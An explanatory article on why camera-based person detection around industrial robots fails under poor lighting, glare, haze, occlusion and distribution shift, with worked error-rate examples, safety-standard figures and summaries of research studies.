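# How lighting, occlusion and other changes in the workplace affect the reliability of industrial robots' perception

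## What must a robot's camera system decide when people are nearby?

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that lifts, welds, packs or carries things in a factory or warehouse. For decades, plants used fences and locked gates to keep people away from these robots. Many newer installations let people and robots share the floor, and some use cameras and machine learning to detect whether a person is close. This software learns from example images instead of following rules an engineer wrote, so its error rate depends on how closely the workplace resembles those images. A failed lamp or a stack of pallets hiding someone's legs can raise the error rate.

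On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot arm fatally injured a man at a pepper-sorting plant in Goseong, a county in the south of South Korea. The man, a robotics company employee in his forties, was checking the sensor of the arm, which lifts boxes of peppers onto pallets, when it pressed him against the conveyor belt and crushed his face and chest. Newspapers in many countries reported that the machine had mistaken him for a box.

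The police account changed within a day. On 8 November officers believed that the sensor had recognised the man as a box, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. This version, from the Yonhap news agency, spread worldwide through reports such as The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023). On 9 November police gave the Associated Press a different account, published by Quartz as *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023). Kang Jin-gi, head of investigations at the local station, said that the robot had no artificial intelligence and simply moved boxes onto pallets. A second officer, who withheld his name, denied that the robot had confused a human with a box. He said that security video showed the man near the robot holding a box, and that the box had probably set off the arm. Police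 said early evidence suggested human error more than a fault in the machine.

The later account deserves more weight, since it is more specific and draws on video. Still, neither account is a finding, as both come from the first two days of an inquiry that had yet to establish whether the machine had a defect. They may also differ less than they seem to. Global News' *Robotic arm crushes man to death in South Korean vegetable packing factory* (2023) took the officer's remark to mean that the robot could not tell the employee from the box. A sensor that registers only that something is at the pick-up point gives the same signal for a box, a man, and a man holding a box. A machine that relies on such a sensor cannot misclassify a person, because it has no category for people. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 599* nevertheless lists the death under AI systems that lack capability or robustness.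 A program assigned that label, and the entry cites two early newspaper reports and no later finding.

Simple sensors have led to deaths elsewhere. After inquiries into an accident at a fertiliser factory, the Western Australian safety regulator described in WorkSafe WA's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013) how an operator went inside the fence of a palletising robot with the power on and accidentally triggered a light sensor, and the arm trapped him against steel rollers. In September 2026 another man died after an accident at a food plant in Goseong, where workers had stopped a palletising robot to deal with a problem and then restarted it. The company said nobody had noticed a contractor still inside, tidying goods on a pallet, as 이 (2026) reported in *고성 오뚜기 관계사 공장서 노동자 끼임 사망 사고…경찰 등 조사*. That investigation is open. None of these accounts mentions learned perception, but they show the need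 it is supposed to meet, which is for a signal that a person is there, whatever else is in the cell.

### From light to motion

In a system with cameras, a decision about a nearby worker begins when light from the ceiling lamps reflects off the worker's jacket and passes through a lens onto an image sensor. Each point on the sensor collects light for perhaps a hundredth of a second, and the camera turns the total into a number, higher for brighter light. The grid of numbers is one frame, and cameras commonly capture 30 frames a second.

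The frame goes to a detector, a model that finds objects in an image and classifies each one. (A classifier only assigns an input to a category, such as person or vehicle.) Both are usually neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose constants a training program has adjusted until the outputs match the labels people gave to thousands of example images. For each object, the detector outputs a rectangle, a category and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score comes from the same arithmetic, and outputs with a score of 0.9 are not guaranteed to be right 90% of the time.

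The system then compares each rectangle's score with a threshold set by the engineer. If the threshold is 0.5, a rectangle with the category "person" and a score of 0.62 counts as a report of a person, and one with a score of 0.41 is discarded. Many systems also require the same result in several frames, so that one odd frame does not halt the line. A separate calculation uses a second lens or a depth sensor to find the distance between the person and the arm. The robot's controller slows the arm if the person is closer than a set distance, and stops it if the person is closer than a second, shorter distance.

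A worker keeps moving while the system detects them and the arm brakes. Suppose the camera and detector need 0.1 seconds, checking that successive frames agree takes another 0.2, and the arm needs 0.5 to brake. Someone walking briskly, at 1.6 metres a second, covers almost 1.3 metres in that time, so the stopping distance has to include it. Waiting for more frames makes the output steadier but requires a larger protected zone. The same trade-off appears in *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing*, in which Hehli, Heiniger and colleagues (2025) used sensors in a robot arm's joints to identify what the arm had bumped into. Taking a majority vote over 8 to 15 successive predictions delayed the answer by an estimated 127 to 232 milliseconds.

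### Why a factory wants categories at all

Some protective systems stop the robot for any object that comes near, without identifying it, and this is good enough for many cells. But it wastes time where things other than people come near all day. If automated vehicles visit a palletising cell 30 times an hour, and each visit stops the robot for 20 seconds, the robot stands still for ten minutes of every hour because of vehicles it could safely have worked beside. A system that can tell people from vehicles needs to stop the robot only for people.

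Robots that rely on touch can also have trouble telling people from objects. According to Hehli and colleagues, earlier touch-based work classified contacts as soft or hard and assumed that soft ones were human. A robot following this rule would mistake a rubber workpiece for a person and be unable to continue its job. The opposite error is worse, because many parts of the human body are fairly hard, and a robot that mistakes one of them for an object may skip its precautions.

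Classifying obstacles adds a new way for the system to fail. A wrong label is harmless if the robot stops for everything it detects. But if the robot is allowed to keep moving past vehicles, a worker mislabeled as a vehicle is as unprotected as one the detector misses.

### Misses and false alarms

A miss, or false negative, occurs when the system fails to report a person who is present, and a false alarm occurs when it reports a person who is not there. Misses endanger people, while false alarms interrupt production and can also create danger, because staff who lose patience with needless stops have a motive to switch the system off.

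The threshold trades one error for the other. Take ten views that contain a person and ten that contain only vehicles or racking, and suppose the detector's highest person score in each view is as follows (the numbers are invented):

- person present: 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.78, 0.66, 0.52, 0.41, 0.18
- no person: 0.72, 0.55, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22, 0.15, 0.11, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02

| Threshold | Misses (of 10) | False alarms (of 10) | Correct answers (of 20) |
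|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 7 | 13 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.1 catches even the worker who scored 0.18, perhaps a man crouching behind a crate, but it also stops the robot for seven of the ten empty views. No threshold can prevent both missed workers and needless stops, because the two sets of scores overlap. Only a better model or a better image can separate them. If the detector draws no rectangle around the man, there is no score to compare, so lowering the threshold cannot help.

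Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor measure of safety. In the last column, it peaks at a threshold of 0.5, where the system misses two people in ten. The best model of Hehli and colleagues reached 91.11% accuracy on a real robot arm with three categories: human (in practice a dummy arm), aluminium and PVC. That figure counts mistaking a PVC tube for aluminium the same as mistaking a human arm for aluminium. The miss rate, the share of person appearances that the system misses, is the useful measure for safety.

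A miss rate also needs a unit, such as misses per frame, per encounter or per hour. At 30 frames per second, someone who crosses the camera's view in two seconds appears in 60 frames. If the detector misses the person in six scattered frames, the miss rate for that crossing is 10% per frame, but the robot may still stop in time, and the crossing doesn't count as a missed encounter. If the detector misses the person in the first 40 frames because they are walking through a dark aisle, the robot may stop too late. The number of misses per hour also depends on how many people walk past.

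### When the workplace differs from the data

All these numbers describe the views on which somebody measured them. In this field a distribution is how often each kind of situation, and so each kind of image, occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution in a model's training or test data and the one it meets in use. Write p(image, label) for the probability that a given image turns up together with a given correct label. It factors in two ways:

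p(image, label) = p(image) × p(label | image) = p(label) × p(image | label)

The vertical bar means "given". Different factors can change, and statisticians have a name for each case.

Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of images, p(image), changes but the correct label for any particular image stays the same. For example, suppose a plant adds a night shift and runs it with half the lamps off. The correct label for a worker in a dim aisle is still "person", but dim aisles now make up a large share of the camera's images and may be rare in the training images.

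Label shift is a change in how common each category is, while people and vehicles look the same as before. Suppose a cell has 100 arrivals an hour, 10 of them people, and its camera system uses a threshold of 0.3 with the error rates in the table. The system misses one person and raises 36 false alarms an hour. In the busy season the plant takes on temporary staff, and 40 of the 100 arrivals are people. The system still misses 10% of them, but that is now four people an hour. Laboratory data can also differ in this way. In the data of Hehli and colleagues, contacts with the dummy arm made up 33% of the training set and 45% of the validation set, so a model that was weaker on one material than on another would have scored differently on the two sets for that reason alone.

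Concept shift is a change in what the labels mean, so that p(label | image) changes. For example, a site's labelling rules might put a tow truck and its seated driver together under "vehicle" because drivers never come near the arm. If the plant then moves the loading point so that drivers do come near it, the driver has to be labelled as a person. The same image now needs a different label, so inspecting the images alone would not reveal the change.

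Real changes often mix the three. A night shift brings less light, and probably fewer people too.

Engineers try to limit the problem by listing the conditions in which the system is meant to work, known as its operational design domain. For a palletising cell, the list might specify the range of light levels, the camera's height, the kinds of vehicle on the floor and the clothing that staff wear, and it might exclude steam or direct sun. Engineers don't claim that the measured error rates hold outside these conditions.

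The list of permitted conditions doesn't include how often each occurs, so a plant can stay within it and still undergo distribution shift, for example when the dimmest permitted light goes from rare to normal. A separate document, the operational profile, estimates those frequencies, with errors of its own. The list can also be incomplete or go out of date. At the Western Australian factory, somebody had added an extra gate to the fence after the robot entered service. The gate had no guarding and left a gap wide enough for a person to squeeze through without triggering any safety device. Engineers call the general problem environmental uncertainty, meaning incomplete knowledge of which working conditions will occur and how often.

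Inspection, cleaning and restarts deserve particular attention. The man who died in Goseong in 2023 was checking a sensor, and the man who died there in 2026 was inside a machine that his colleagues had stopped for repairs. In March 2023, a robot at a car-parts factory in Gunsan badly injured a worker who was examining it, according to the Associated Press report in Quartz. The Asia Business Daily reports that a woman in Jangseong died while cleaning robot equipment after a colleague accidentally started it. Four press reports are weak evidence of how often such accidents happen. The newspaper's national figures, which count 355 people hurt or killed by industrial robots between 2011 and 2020, including 29 deaths, do not separate maintenance from production. But someone who gathers training images during ordinary production will collect few pictures of people bent over inside the cell, where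 these accidents happened.

### How rare a dangerous failure has to be

A safety function is a machine function whose failure can immediately raise the risk of injury, such as stopping when a person approaches. ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades these functions by their average probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFHd). The grades, called performance levels, run from "a" (least demanding) to "e" (most demanding).

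| Performance level | PFHd | Roughly one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 10 million to 100 million hours |

Collaborative robot applications, in which people and robots work in the same space, commonly target level d, which allows between one in ten million and one in a million dangerous failures per hour. At that rate, a machine running day and night would fail dangerously once every 114 to 1,140 years on average, and a thousand such machines would have between one and nine dangerous failures a year.

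Engineers usually calculate a PFHd from the failure rates of relays, sensors and processors and the chance that the machine's self-checks catch a fault. This calculation leaves out a detector's misses, because a detector can miss a person even when every component works. For a comparison of scale, suppose ten people an hour walk up to a robot, the stop depends on the detector alone, and every missed encounter counts as a dangerous failure. To keep the probability of a dangerous failure below one in a million per hour, the detector could miss at most one encounter in ten million. Hehli and colleagues' touch-based classifier, presented as a proof of concept, misclassified about nine contacts in a hundred, even with the same robot motions as in its training data.

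## How do lighting and other changes at the camera cause a classifier to fail?

The number that a camera records at each pixel depends on the lighting as much as on the object in view. In simplified form,

pixel value = f(k × L × R + noise)

Here L is the light falling on a surface, R is the fraction that the surface reflects towards the camera, and k stands for the exposure time and the size of the lens opening. The function f is the sensor's response, which turns the collected light into a number, often between 0 and 255. A work jacket might reflect 60% of the light and the floor 30%. If a stack of crates casts a shadow that halves the light on the jacket, both produce the same number, and the jacket's outline disappears.

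Dim light also makes the image noisy. Photons arrive at random moments, so if a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N from frame to frame. With 10,000 photons the variation is 100, and the signal-to-noise ratio (the signal divided by its random variation) is 100. With 100 photons the variation is 10, and the ratio is 10. The electronics add read noise. If read noise is 5 electrons and each photon frees one electron, the dim pixel's total noise is √(100 + 25), or about 11 electrons, and its ratio drops to about 9. The same read noise barely changes the bright pixel's ratio.

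If the wall behind the jacket reflects 10% less light than the jacket does, the two surfaces give 10,000 and 9,000 electrons in good light, a gap ten times the noise. In dim light they give 100 and 90, and the gap is smaller than the noise. Amplifying the signal brightens the picture but multiplies the gap and the noise by the same factor.

A hundredfold loss of light is not extreme. It is about 6.6 stops, where each stop is a halving of the light. In *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, Feng and Zhou (2026) measured a difference of 6.7 stops between the well-lit and low-light frames in a set of driving recordings. A camera can compensate by keeping its shutter open longer, but then moving people blur. Someone walking at 1.6 metres a second moves 1.6 centimetres in a hundredth of a second and more than 5 centimetres in a thirtieth.

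### Glare, shadows and flicker

Each pixel can also record only a limited amount of light. In the camera that Feng and Zhou simulated, a pixel holds at most 10,000 electrons, and any surface bright enough to fill it produces the same maximum value. A sunlit loading door can therefore become a blank white patch while the worker standing in front of it comes out nearly black, and later processing can't restore detail that the sensor didn't record.

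Automatic exposure corrects for such changes, but with a delay. Feng and Zhou rendered the view from a camera moving out of a construction tunnel into a sunlit yard, where its exposure control took about half a second to adapt. At the exit, 35% of the pixels saturated, and the detector using the ordinary camera found none of the three labelled vehicles in view. A robot vehicle leaving a dark warehouse goes through the same change, and a person walking towards it covers 80 centimetres in half a second.

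Automatic white balance can cause a classifier to fail even in good light. It rescales red, green and blue so that the scene as a whole looks neutral. When a large orange machine fills the view, the camera may shift the entire image towards blue, including the safety vest of the worker beside it.

Hard shadows create edges where no object ends, and a shadow across a worker's chest can make the body look like two shapes. Polished metal produces highlights that move with the lamp or the camera, and it can reflect a person standing somewhere else. Many lamps on mains power brighten and dim 100 or 120 times a second. A camera with a short exposure captures them at different points in this cycle, so brightness changes from frame to frame. A system that waits for several matching frames may then wait longer.

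Engineers can prevent some of these problems by changing the lighting or the camera. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a production line at the manufacturer Silverline where glare and shadows from overhead lamps on metal and glass products degraded a defect-detection model. The engineers added and moved lamps to even out the light, fitted a polarising lens and added images taken under the new lighting to the training data. Afterwards, the module that finds and tracks the products came close to 100% accuracy on its validation images. That figure applies to the new arrangement of lamps, so engineers need to recheck the accuracy if they replace or move them.

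### Steam, dirt and a camera out of place

Steam, smoke and dust dim the light from an object and add light of their own. The usual model is

I = J × t + A × (1 − t)

where J is the pixel value in clear air, t is the fraction of light that gets through, and A is the brightness of the haze. Take a jacket with a value of 180, a wall with 100, and steam with a brightness of 200 that lets 30% of the light through. The jacket becomes 194 and the wall 170, so a gap of 80 has shrunk to 24.

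Conditions that leave images with similar contrast can differ greatly in how many people they cause a detector to miss. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) added nine simulated conditions to drone photographs from search-and-rescue datasets. Their heaviest smoke and heaviest dust left almost the same contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489 on their scale), but the detector YOLOv11 found 39% of the people under one and 6% under the other. A plant with steam would therefore need to test its detector with steam, since results from another condition with similar contrast may not apply.

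Dirt on the lens has a similar effect to haze, but a smear or droplet stays in the same place in every frame, so waiting for more frames does not help if it covers the worker. Vibration blurs the picture the same way a moving subject does.

If somebody knocks the camera, the picture may still be clear and the detector still finds the worker, but the system puts them in the wrong place. A rotation of one degree shifts the estimated position of a person five metres away by about 9 centimetres. A larger displacement also changes the view, for example from whole bodies to heads and shoulders, which may be rare in the training images.

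### Depth cameras

Many depth cameras send out infrared light and calculate distance from its return time or from the way a projected pattern lands on the scene. Sunlight also contains infrared, which adds noise to the measurement. If the camera's own light produces 1,000 electrons in a pixel, the random variation is about 32 electrons, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 32. If sunlight adds 9,000 electrons, the variation rises to 100 and the ratio falls to 10. The camera can subtract the average sunlight, but the random variation remains.

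Polished steel may reflect the infrared beam away from the camera, which leaves a hole in the depth image. The hole is dangerous if the software treats missing depth as empty space. The beam may also bounce off a second surface before it reaches the camera, and the longer path makes the steel seem further away than it is.

How much darkness affects detection can depend greatly on the camera system. Liu, Chen and Liu (2022) describe an early experiment in *Task-Agnostic Adaptation for Safe Human-Robot Handover*, in which a robot arm passed objects to a person. They tested a RealSense camera with the pose-estimation program OpenPose and a Kinect camera, measuring the standard deviation of the right wrist's detected position over ten consecutive frames. In bright light, it was below 1 centimetre for both systems. In the dark, the RealSense system's standard deviation rose from 0.10, 0.40 and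 0.75 centimetres along the three axes to 0.98, 6.08 and 10.69, while the Kinect's stayed below 0.6 centimetres on every axis.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the Kinect's tracking of the body over time, whereas OpenPose treats each frame separately. Another likely reason is that the Kinect finds the body in a depth image lit by its own infrared, while OpenPose relies on the colour image. Their robot held the object further from the person as the spread grew. This works when poor light makes the estimate jump about, but not when the estimate is steady and wrong, for instance when the software has mistaken a coat hanging on a chair for a person.

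### What changes inside the network

The first layer of a typical image network computes weighted sums over small patches of pixels, adds a constant to each, and replaces negative results with zero. Consider a filter that subtracts the left pixel from the right one and then subtracts 20. At the edge of a jacket, where the values go from 150 to 200, its output is 30. With a quarter of the light, the values are 37.5 and 50. They differ by only 12.5, which is less than 20, so the output is zero. The ratio between the brightness of the jacket and the background hasn't changed, but the network learned the constant from brighter images.

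Noise causes the opposite error, because random differences larger than 20 register as edges on a blank floor. Later layers, which combine edges into parts such as shoulders and arms, then receive some false edges and miss some real ones. Many networks rescale their inputs or intermediate values, which offsets an even dimming of the whole picture. Rescaling does little to correct a shadow across half the picture and can't correct saturated pixels.

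### When light predicts the label

A network can also learn to classify parts by the lighting in their images. Suppose a factory photographs its good parts during the day and its defective ones in the evening. A classifier trained on these photographs can separate the two groups by brightness alone. If it does, it will score well on test images from the same collection but reject good parts when the light is dim.

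The same can happen with people. Suppose half of the daytime training images contain a person, but only 5% of the night images do. The camera then records a blurry upright shape that is four times as likely to appear when a person is present as when nobody is. A model that has learned these frequencies multiplies the odds of a person being present in that lighting by 4. By day the odds become 1 × 4 = 4, which gives a score of 0.80. At night they become (0.05 / 0.95) × 4, or about 0.21, which gives a score of 0.17. With a threshold of 0.5, the system stops for the shape by day but not at night. If the plant later adds staff to the night shift, the lower score is no longer justified, and the system will keep missing people until someone retrains it.

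Changes in lighting can also shift the scores that defect-detection models assign. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) reports that a darkened image of a good part can receive a higher defect score than a clear image of a bad one, so no single threshold works for both conditions. The paper measures performance by the probability that a defective image outscores a good one. It divides the loss under changed conditions into errors in ranking images taken in the same condition and errors caused by scores shifting between conditions. One method, CSAD, lost 29.6 points, 22.7 of them from ranking errors within the same condition. Another, SALAD, lost 34.1 points, 23.3 of them from score shifts between conditions. A separate threshold for each lighting condition could therefore recover much of SALAD's loss but little of CSAD's.

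When dark images are added to the training data to make a classifier more reliable in low light, their effect can depend on other factors, such as the background. *The Power of Light* (2026) varied the light level in computer-generated training images of factory parts. Against an empty background, low light gave detection rates of 65.5% and 71.3% for one part in two experiments. Against a cluttered factory background, the rate was 11.3% with low light, 72.5% with medium light and 78.5% with high light. An engineer who varied only the light or only the background would not have found this interaction.

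### What tests with factory parts have measured

Daneshmand (2025), in *Robust Component Detection for Flexible Manufacturing*, tested a detector on a pen-assembly line at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, where robots pick up caps and barrels that lie in any orientation. The detector, a Mask R-CNN network that outlines each object, was trained on 8 images containing 87 parts and tested on 102 images under four kinds of lighting.

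| Lighting | Test images | Parts found (recall) | Parts missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-lit | 31 | 93.2% | 6.8 |
| Intense ambient | 20 | 91.5% | 8.5 |
| Dark | 20 | 89.1% | 10.9 |
| Back-lit | 31 | 88.7% | 11.3 |

Daneshmand's abstract reports 95% detection accuracy across lighting conditions, but the results give a mean accuracy of 93.4% and a mean recall of 90.6%. The detector missed about two-thirds more parts with light from behind than with light from the front, a difference not visible in either mean. A plant whose camera faces a window will get the back-lit miss rate for much of the day. The test also provides little evidence about unfamiliar light, since Daneshmand deliberately included varied lighting in the training images. The roughly 200 parts tested in the dark came from only 20 images, with about ten parts in each.

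*A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) tested another assembly system with the room lights on and off and found a larger loss. Recall was 85.33% with the lights on and dropped by about 20% with them off, because the metal parts were harder to see and shadows hid their edges. Precision, the share of reported objects that are really there, barely changed, from 97.89% to 96.86%, so checking only the objects the detector reported would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

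In *Snap, Segment, Deploy*, Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for smart glasses that recognises gearbox parts. They made 4,000 training images by pasting cut-out pictures of the parts onto 12 factory backgrounds. The test set was 196 real photographs plus ten altered copies of each, with blur, noise or changed colour and brightness. On artificial validation images, the small detector scored above 95 out of 100 before its second round of training. On the test set it scored 20, and improved training and processing raised this to 30.

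Lighting can explain only part of that gap, because the cameras and backgrounds also differed. Wen and colleagues give examples of the altered copies' effect but don't report a score for each alteration. In one example, sensor noise made the detector miss every part. In another, a change too slight for a viewer to notice made it confuse one part with a similar one.

### Finding people in the dark

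Tests with people come mostly from roads and drones. Feng and Zhou used recordings from an ordinary colour camera and an event camera that shared one view of the road from behind a car's windscreen. An event camera's pixels report only changes in brightness. In low light, the ordinary camera's detector found 38% of the people per frame and the event camera's found 69%. For distant people who appeared small in the image, the figures were 3% and 30%.

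The ordinary camera found only 47% of people even in well-lit frames, so darkness alone does not explain its poor result. The night and day scenes also differed in content. To isolate the effect of light, Feng and Zhou artificially darkened six of the brighter recordings, adding realistic photon noise and an automatic gain that could amplify the signal up to 16 times. They measured average precision, which combines missed objects and false alarms over many thresholds. The ordinary camera's detector kept 87% of its original score after a loss of 3 stops, 36% after 6 and 18% after 7. Each stop halves the light, so a gain of 16 makes up for 4 stops. Performance held while the camera could still compensate, then fell steeply. An engineer who tested only at 1, 2 and 3 stops would have had little warning of this drop.

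In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained three detectors of different designs on daylight drone images and then simulated a loss of about 4.5 stops of light. None of the detectors found anyone in either of the two datasets. They also found only 2 of 759 people in 300 real night-time drone photographs. These numbers should not be applied to a robot cell, where people are larger in the image and the camera would probably amplify a dim picture before the detector received it. But when a detector fails this way, an operator sees the same empty result as when the area is deserted.

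Training on dark images helps, within limits. In Feng and Zhou's comparison, a detector scored 9.0 in low light with only its general-purpose training and 21.3 after further training on the driving recordings. Its score in well-lit scenes hardly changed, but its score on overexposed frames fell from 37.8 to 23.8, possibly because such frames were rare in the new training data. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained on milder simulated darkness and raised the share of people detected at the most severe level by 6 to 19 percentage points, but the improvement did not carry over to real night photographs.

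Simulated darkness may understate how much low light harms a classifier, because it often leaves out the sensor's effects on the image. Lowering the pixel values in a finished image darkens it without adding photon noise, and a test of this kind in *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reduced accuracy by only 4%. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) instead uses 202,000 pictures, made by repeatedly photographing 2,000 images with a real camera under different lighting and camera settings. It concludes that the usual digital alterations do not reproduce these changes.

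### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

Vision models can probably cope with moderate changes. The best evidence comes from large models that learn general visual features from huge image collections. A detector built on Meta's DINOv3, which has seven billion parameters, scored 66.1 on the standard COCO benchmark and 66.4 on COCO-O, a companion set with unusual images such as drawings and bad weather, according to *DINOv3* (2025). Detectors usually do much worse on the second set. But COCO-O does not test lighting as such, and a model of this size may be too slow for a robot that has to react within a fraction of a second. By comparison, the detector in the smart-glasses study had 2.6 million parameters.

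Measurements inside the networks agree with this. *PixIE* (2026) compared several pretrained models' features for clean images and low-light versions of the same images. In the deepest layer examined, DINOv3's features changed the least. In *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025), the earlier DINOv2 kept 92% of its performance under adverse conditions when matching points between pictures. Stable features should help a detector, but neither result measures how many people a detector finds.

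The advantage shrinks when images are severely degraded. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) calls several detectors that accept free-text descriptions, including Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, remarkably robust to corrupted images. *Evaluating the Performance of Open-Vocabulary Object Detection in Low-quality Image* (2025) tested six similar detectors and found large drops in all of them under severe corruption. These findings are compatible because a detector can perform well on average across mild and severe corruption but still be unusable at the worst level. Models that answer questions about images have the same weakness. In *SynDORBench* (2026), many of them reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.8 by day, but none did at night. Using a larger model does not necessarily help, since smaller models in the Gemma 3 family tended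 to do better than larger ones.

MVTec AD 2, a benchmark for factory inspection, shows eight kinds of product under at least four lighting conditions each. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that an established method, MSFlow, lost 51.1% on a score for outlining defects when the test mixed lighting conditions. A newer method, INP-Former, seems to do much better. In *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026), overexposure changed the scores of two versions by about one percentage point or less, and one of the other lighting changes lowered the outlining score by 4 to 9 points.

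However, the comparison favors the newer method because *Reproducing INP-Former* scored each lighting condition separately. This hides the kind of loss that dominated for SALAD, where scores shift between conditions and a single threshold stops working. It also used one training run and only 4 to 12 normal images for each product and condition. Results on defects also don't transfer directly to people. The case for using newer models to detect a dimly lit worker near a robot is inferred from other tasks. In tests on people in the dark, including those from 2026, ordinary cameras still missed most of them.

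### Should a machine see whatever a human can see?

These experiments don't establish how much change a system should tolerate. Hu, Salay and colleagues proposed in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) that if a change to an image does not affect a human's decision, it should not affect the machine's.

To make the rule testable, Hu and colleagues used an existing formula that estimates how much of an image's visible information survives an alteration, on a scale where 1 means all of it. They defined the visual change as 1 minus that value, and counted changes that people can't see, or that improve the picture, as 0. About 2,000 participants looked at each image for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it showed a car. For each of eight alterations, including brightness, blur and frost, the researchers found the visual change at which human accuracy dropped significantly.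 For frost, it was 0.84.

Within that range, the classifier must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals. It must also give the same answers for both about as often as it does when the change is minimal. The second requirement can be checked without correct labels, and it exposes a classifier whose accuracy holds steady only because new errors replace old ones. Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence.

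Part of that failure comes from the statistical rule for passing. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, was right on 99.53% of original images and 99.08% of images with added noise, a drop of 0.45 percentage points with a standard error of 0.61. To pass, the drop plus 1.645 standard errors must be zero or less, and here it is 1.45. With that standard error, a model would have to score a full percentage point higher on the noisy images, which is impossible for a model that already scores 99.53% on the originals. Testing on more images would shrink the standard error, but a model with exactly equal accuracy on both sets would still fail 95% of the time. A rule that allowed a small, stated loss would be more useful.

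The choice of alterations also limits the results. Hu and colleagues started from a checklist of hazards for computer vision and removed the entries that involve time, such as flicker and slow exposure control, because a change to a single image cannot represent them. They also applied one alteration at a time and gave every setting equal weight, whereas a real plant may have steam and dim light together every morning and never have frost. The human results apply to one task and one kind of image, so a company would have to repeat the experiment with pictures of workers in its own halls.

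Even a system that met all the requirements could be unsafe. The requirements compare a model with its own performance on unaltered images, so a model that misses a tenth of workers in good light can pass if it also misses a tenth in shadow. They also do not apply to scenes where people cannot see. In Feng and Zhou's darkest recordings, annotators marked people on images reconstructed from the event camera so that the labels would not depend on the colour camera. A robot can injure someone in such a scene even if a human looking at the colour image would not notice them.

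## How do occlusion, posture and clothing hide a person from a classifier?

Occlusion occurs when something between a sensor and an object hides part or all of the object. If a crate stands between the camera and a worker, better lamps do not help. Unlike bad light, which degrades the whole picture, an obstacle removes one piece completely and leaves most of the picture sharp.

Hiding parts of a person's body can greatly lower a classifier's score. Suppose a model starts from odds of 1 to 20 that a patch of the image contains a person. A head shape is ten times as likely to appear there when a person is present as when nobody is, a torso shape five times as likely, and a pair of legs eight times as likely. With all three in view, the odds become 1/20 × 10 × 5 × 8 = 20, which gives a score of 0.95. If a crate hides the legs, the odds are 2.5 and the score is 0.71. If the worker also bends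 his head behind the robot's arm, only the torso is left, and the score drops to 0.20. A real network loses evidence in much the same way, although it doesn't keep a separate factor for each body part.

The visible part of a person may also resemble something else. A worker standing behind a pallet truck, visible only from the chest up, can look like part of the load. When someone holds a carton against his chest, the image shows cardboard where the detector's training images mostly showed a shirt.

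### When two workers overlap

A detector usually draws many rectangles around the same person, and a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the rectangle with the highest score, deletes every other rectangle of the same category that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the remaining rectangles. The overlap is the area two rectangles share divided by the total area they cover together.

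This step can remove the detection of a real person. Two workers standing close together might each be in a rectangle 60 pixels wide and 180 tall, with one rectangle 15 pixels to the right of the other. The rectangles share 45 × 180 pixels and together cover 75 × 180, so the overlap is 0.6. With a limit of 0.5, the step removes the rectangle with the lower score. A limit of 0.7 would keep both workers but also leave more duplicates around people standing alone. The robot may still slow down for the worker it detects, but the other could be closer to the arm, because the arm and the camera are in different places.

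Some newer detectors, called detection transformers, output a set of objects directly and don't need this clean-up step, according to *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids for blind people. That alone does not make them good at finding hidden people. *PMMA* (2026) compared seven detectors on images of pedestrians, some using canes or other mobility aids. DINO, a detection transformer unrelated to Meta's DINOv3, scored best when nothing hid the people but did poorly under partial and full occlusion. Faster R-CNN and YOLOX, which normally use the clean-up step, and Deformable DETR, which does not, generally did best across the occlusion levels.

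### Partly hidden and completely hidden

Partial occlusion leaves some evidence of a person in the image, and a better detector can use more of it. But if a crate hides the person completely, the image is the same as one of a crate with nobody behind it, so no classifier can distinguish the two.

A system can still work out where a hidden person could be. A depth camera measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction but can't see beyond it, so a cautious system treats the unseen space near the robot as occupied. Suppose the edge of the area hidden by a shelf is 1 metre from the arm. Someone stepping out at 1.6 metres a second reaches the arm in 0.63 seconds. If detection takes 0.3 seconds, as in the earlier stopping example, the arm has 0.33 seconds to brake, so it must already be moving slowly enough to stop in that time. The robot therefore runs slowly all day even when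 nobody is behind the shelf, which gives the plant a good reason to move the shelf.

Partial occlusion leaves a trace that software can measure. Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion for Free*, estimated each pedestrian's distance in two ways. The first uses apparent height:

distance = f × S / h

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, S is a typical body height and h is the height of the rectangle in pixels. The second takes nearly the smallest distance that a depth-estimating network assigns to any point inside the rectangle. For a fully visible pedestrian in one image, the two methods gave 10.5 and 10.7 metres. For a partly hidden one they gave 20.8 and 13.6, because the nearest surface in the rectangle belonged to the obstacle.

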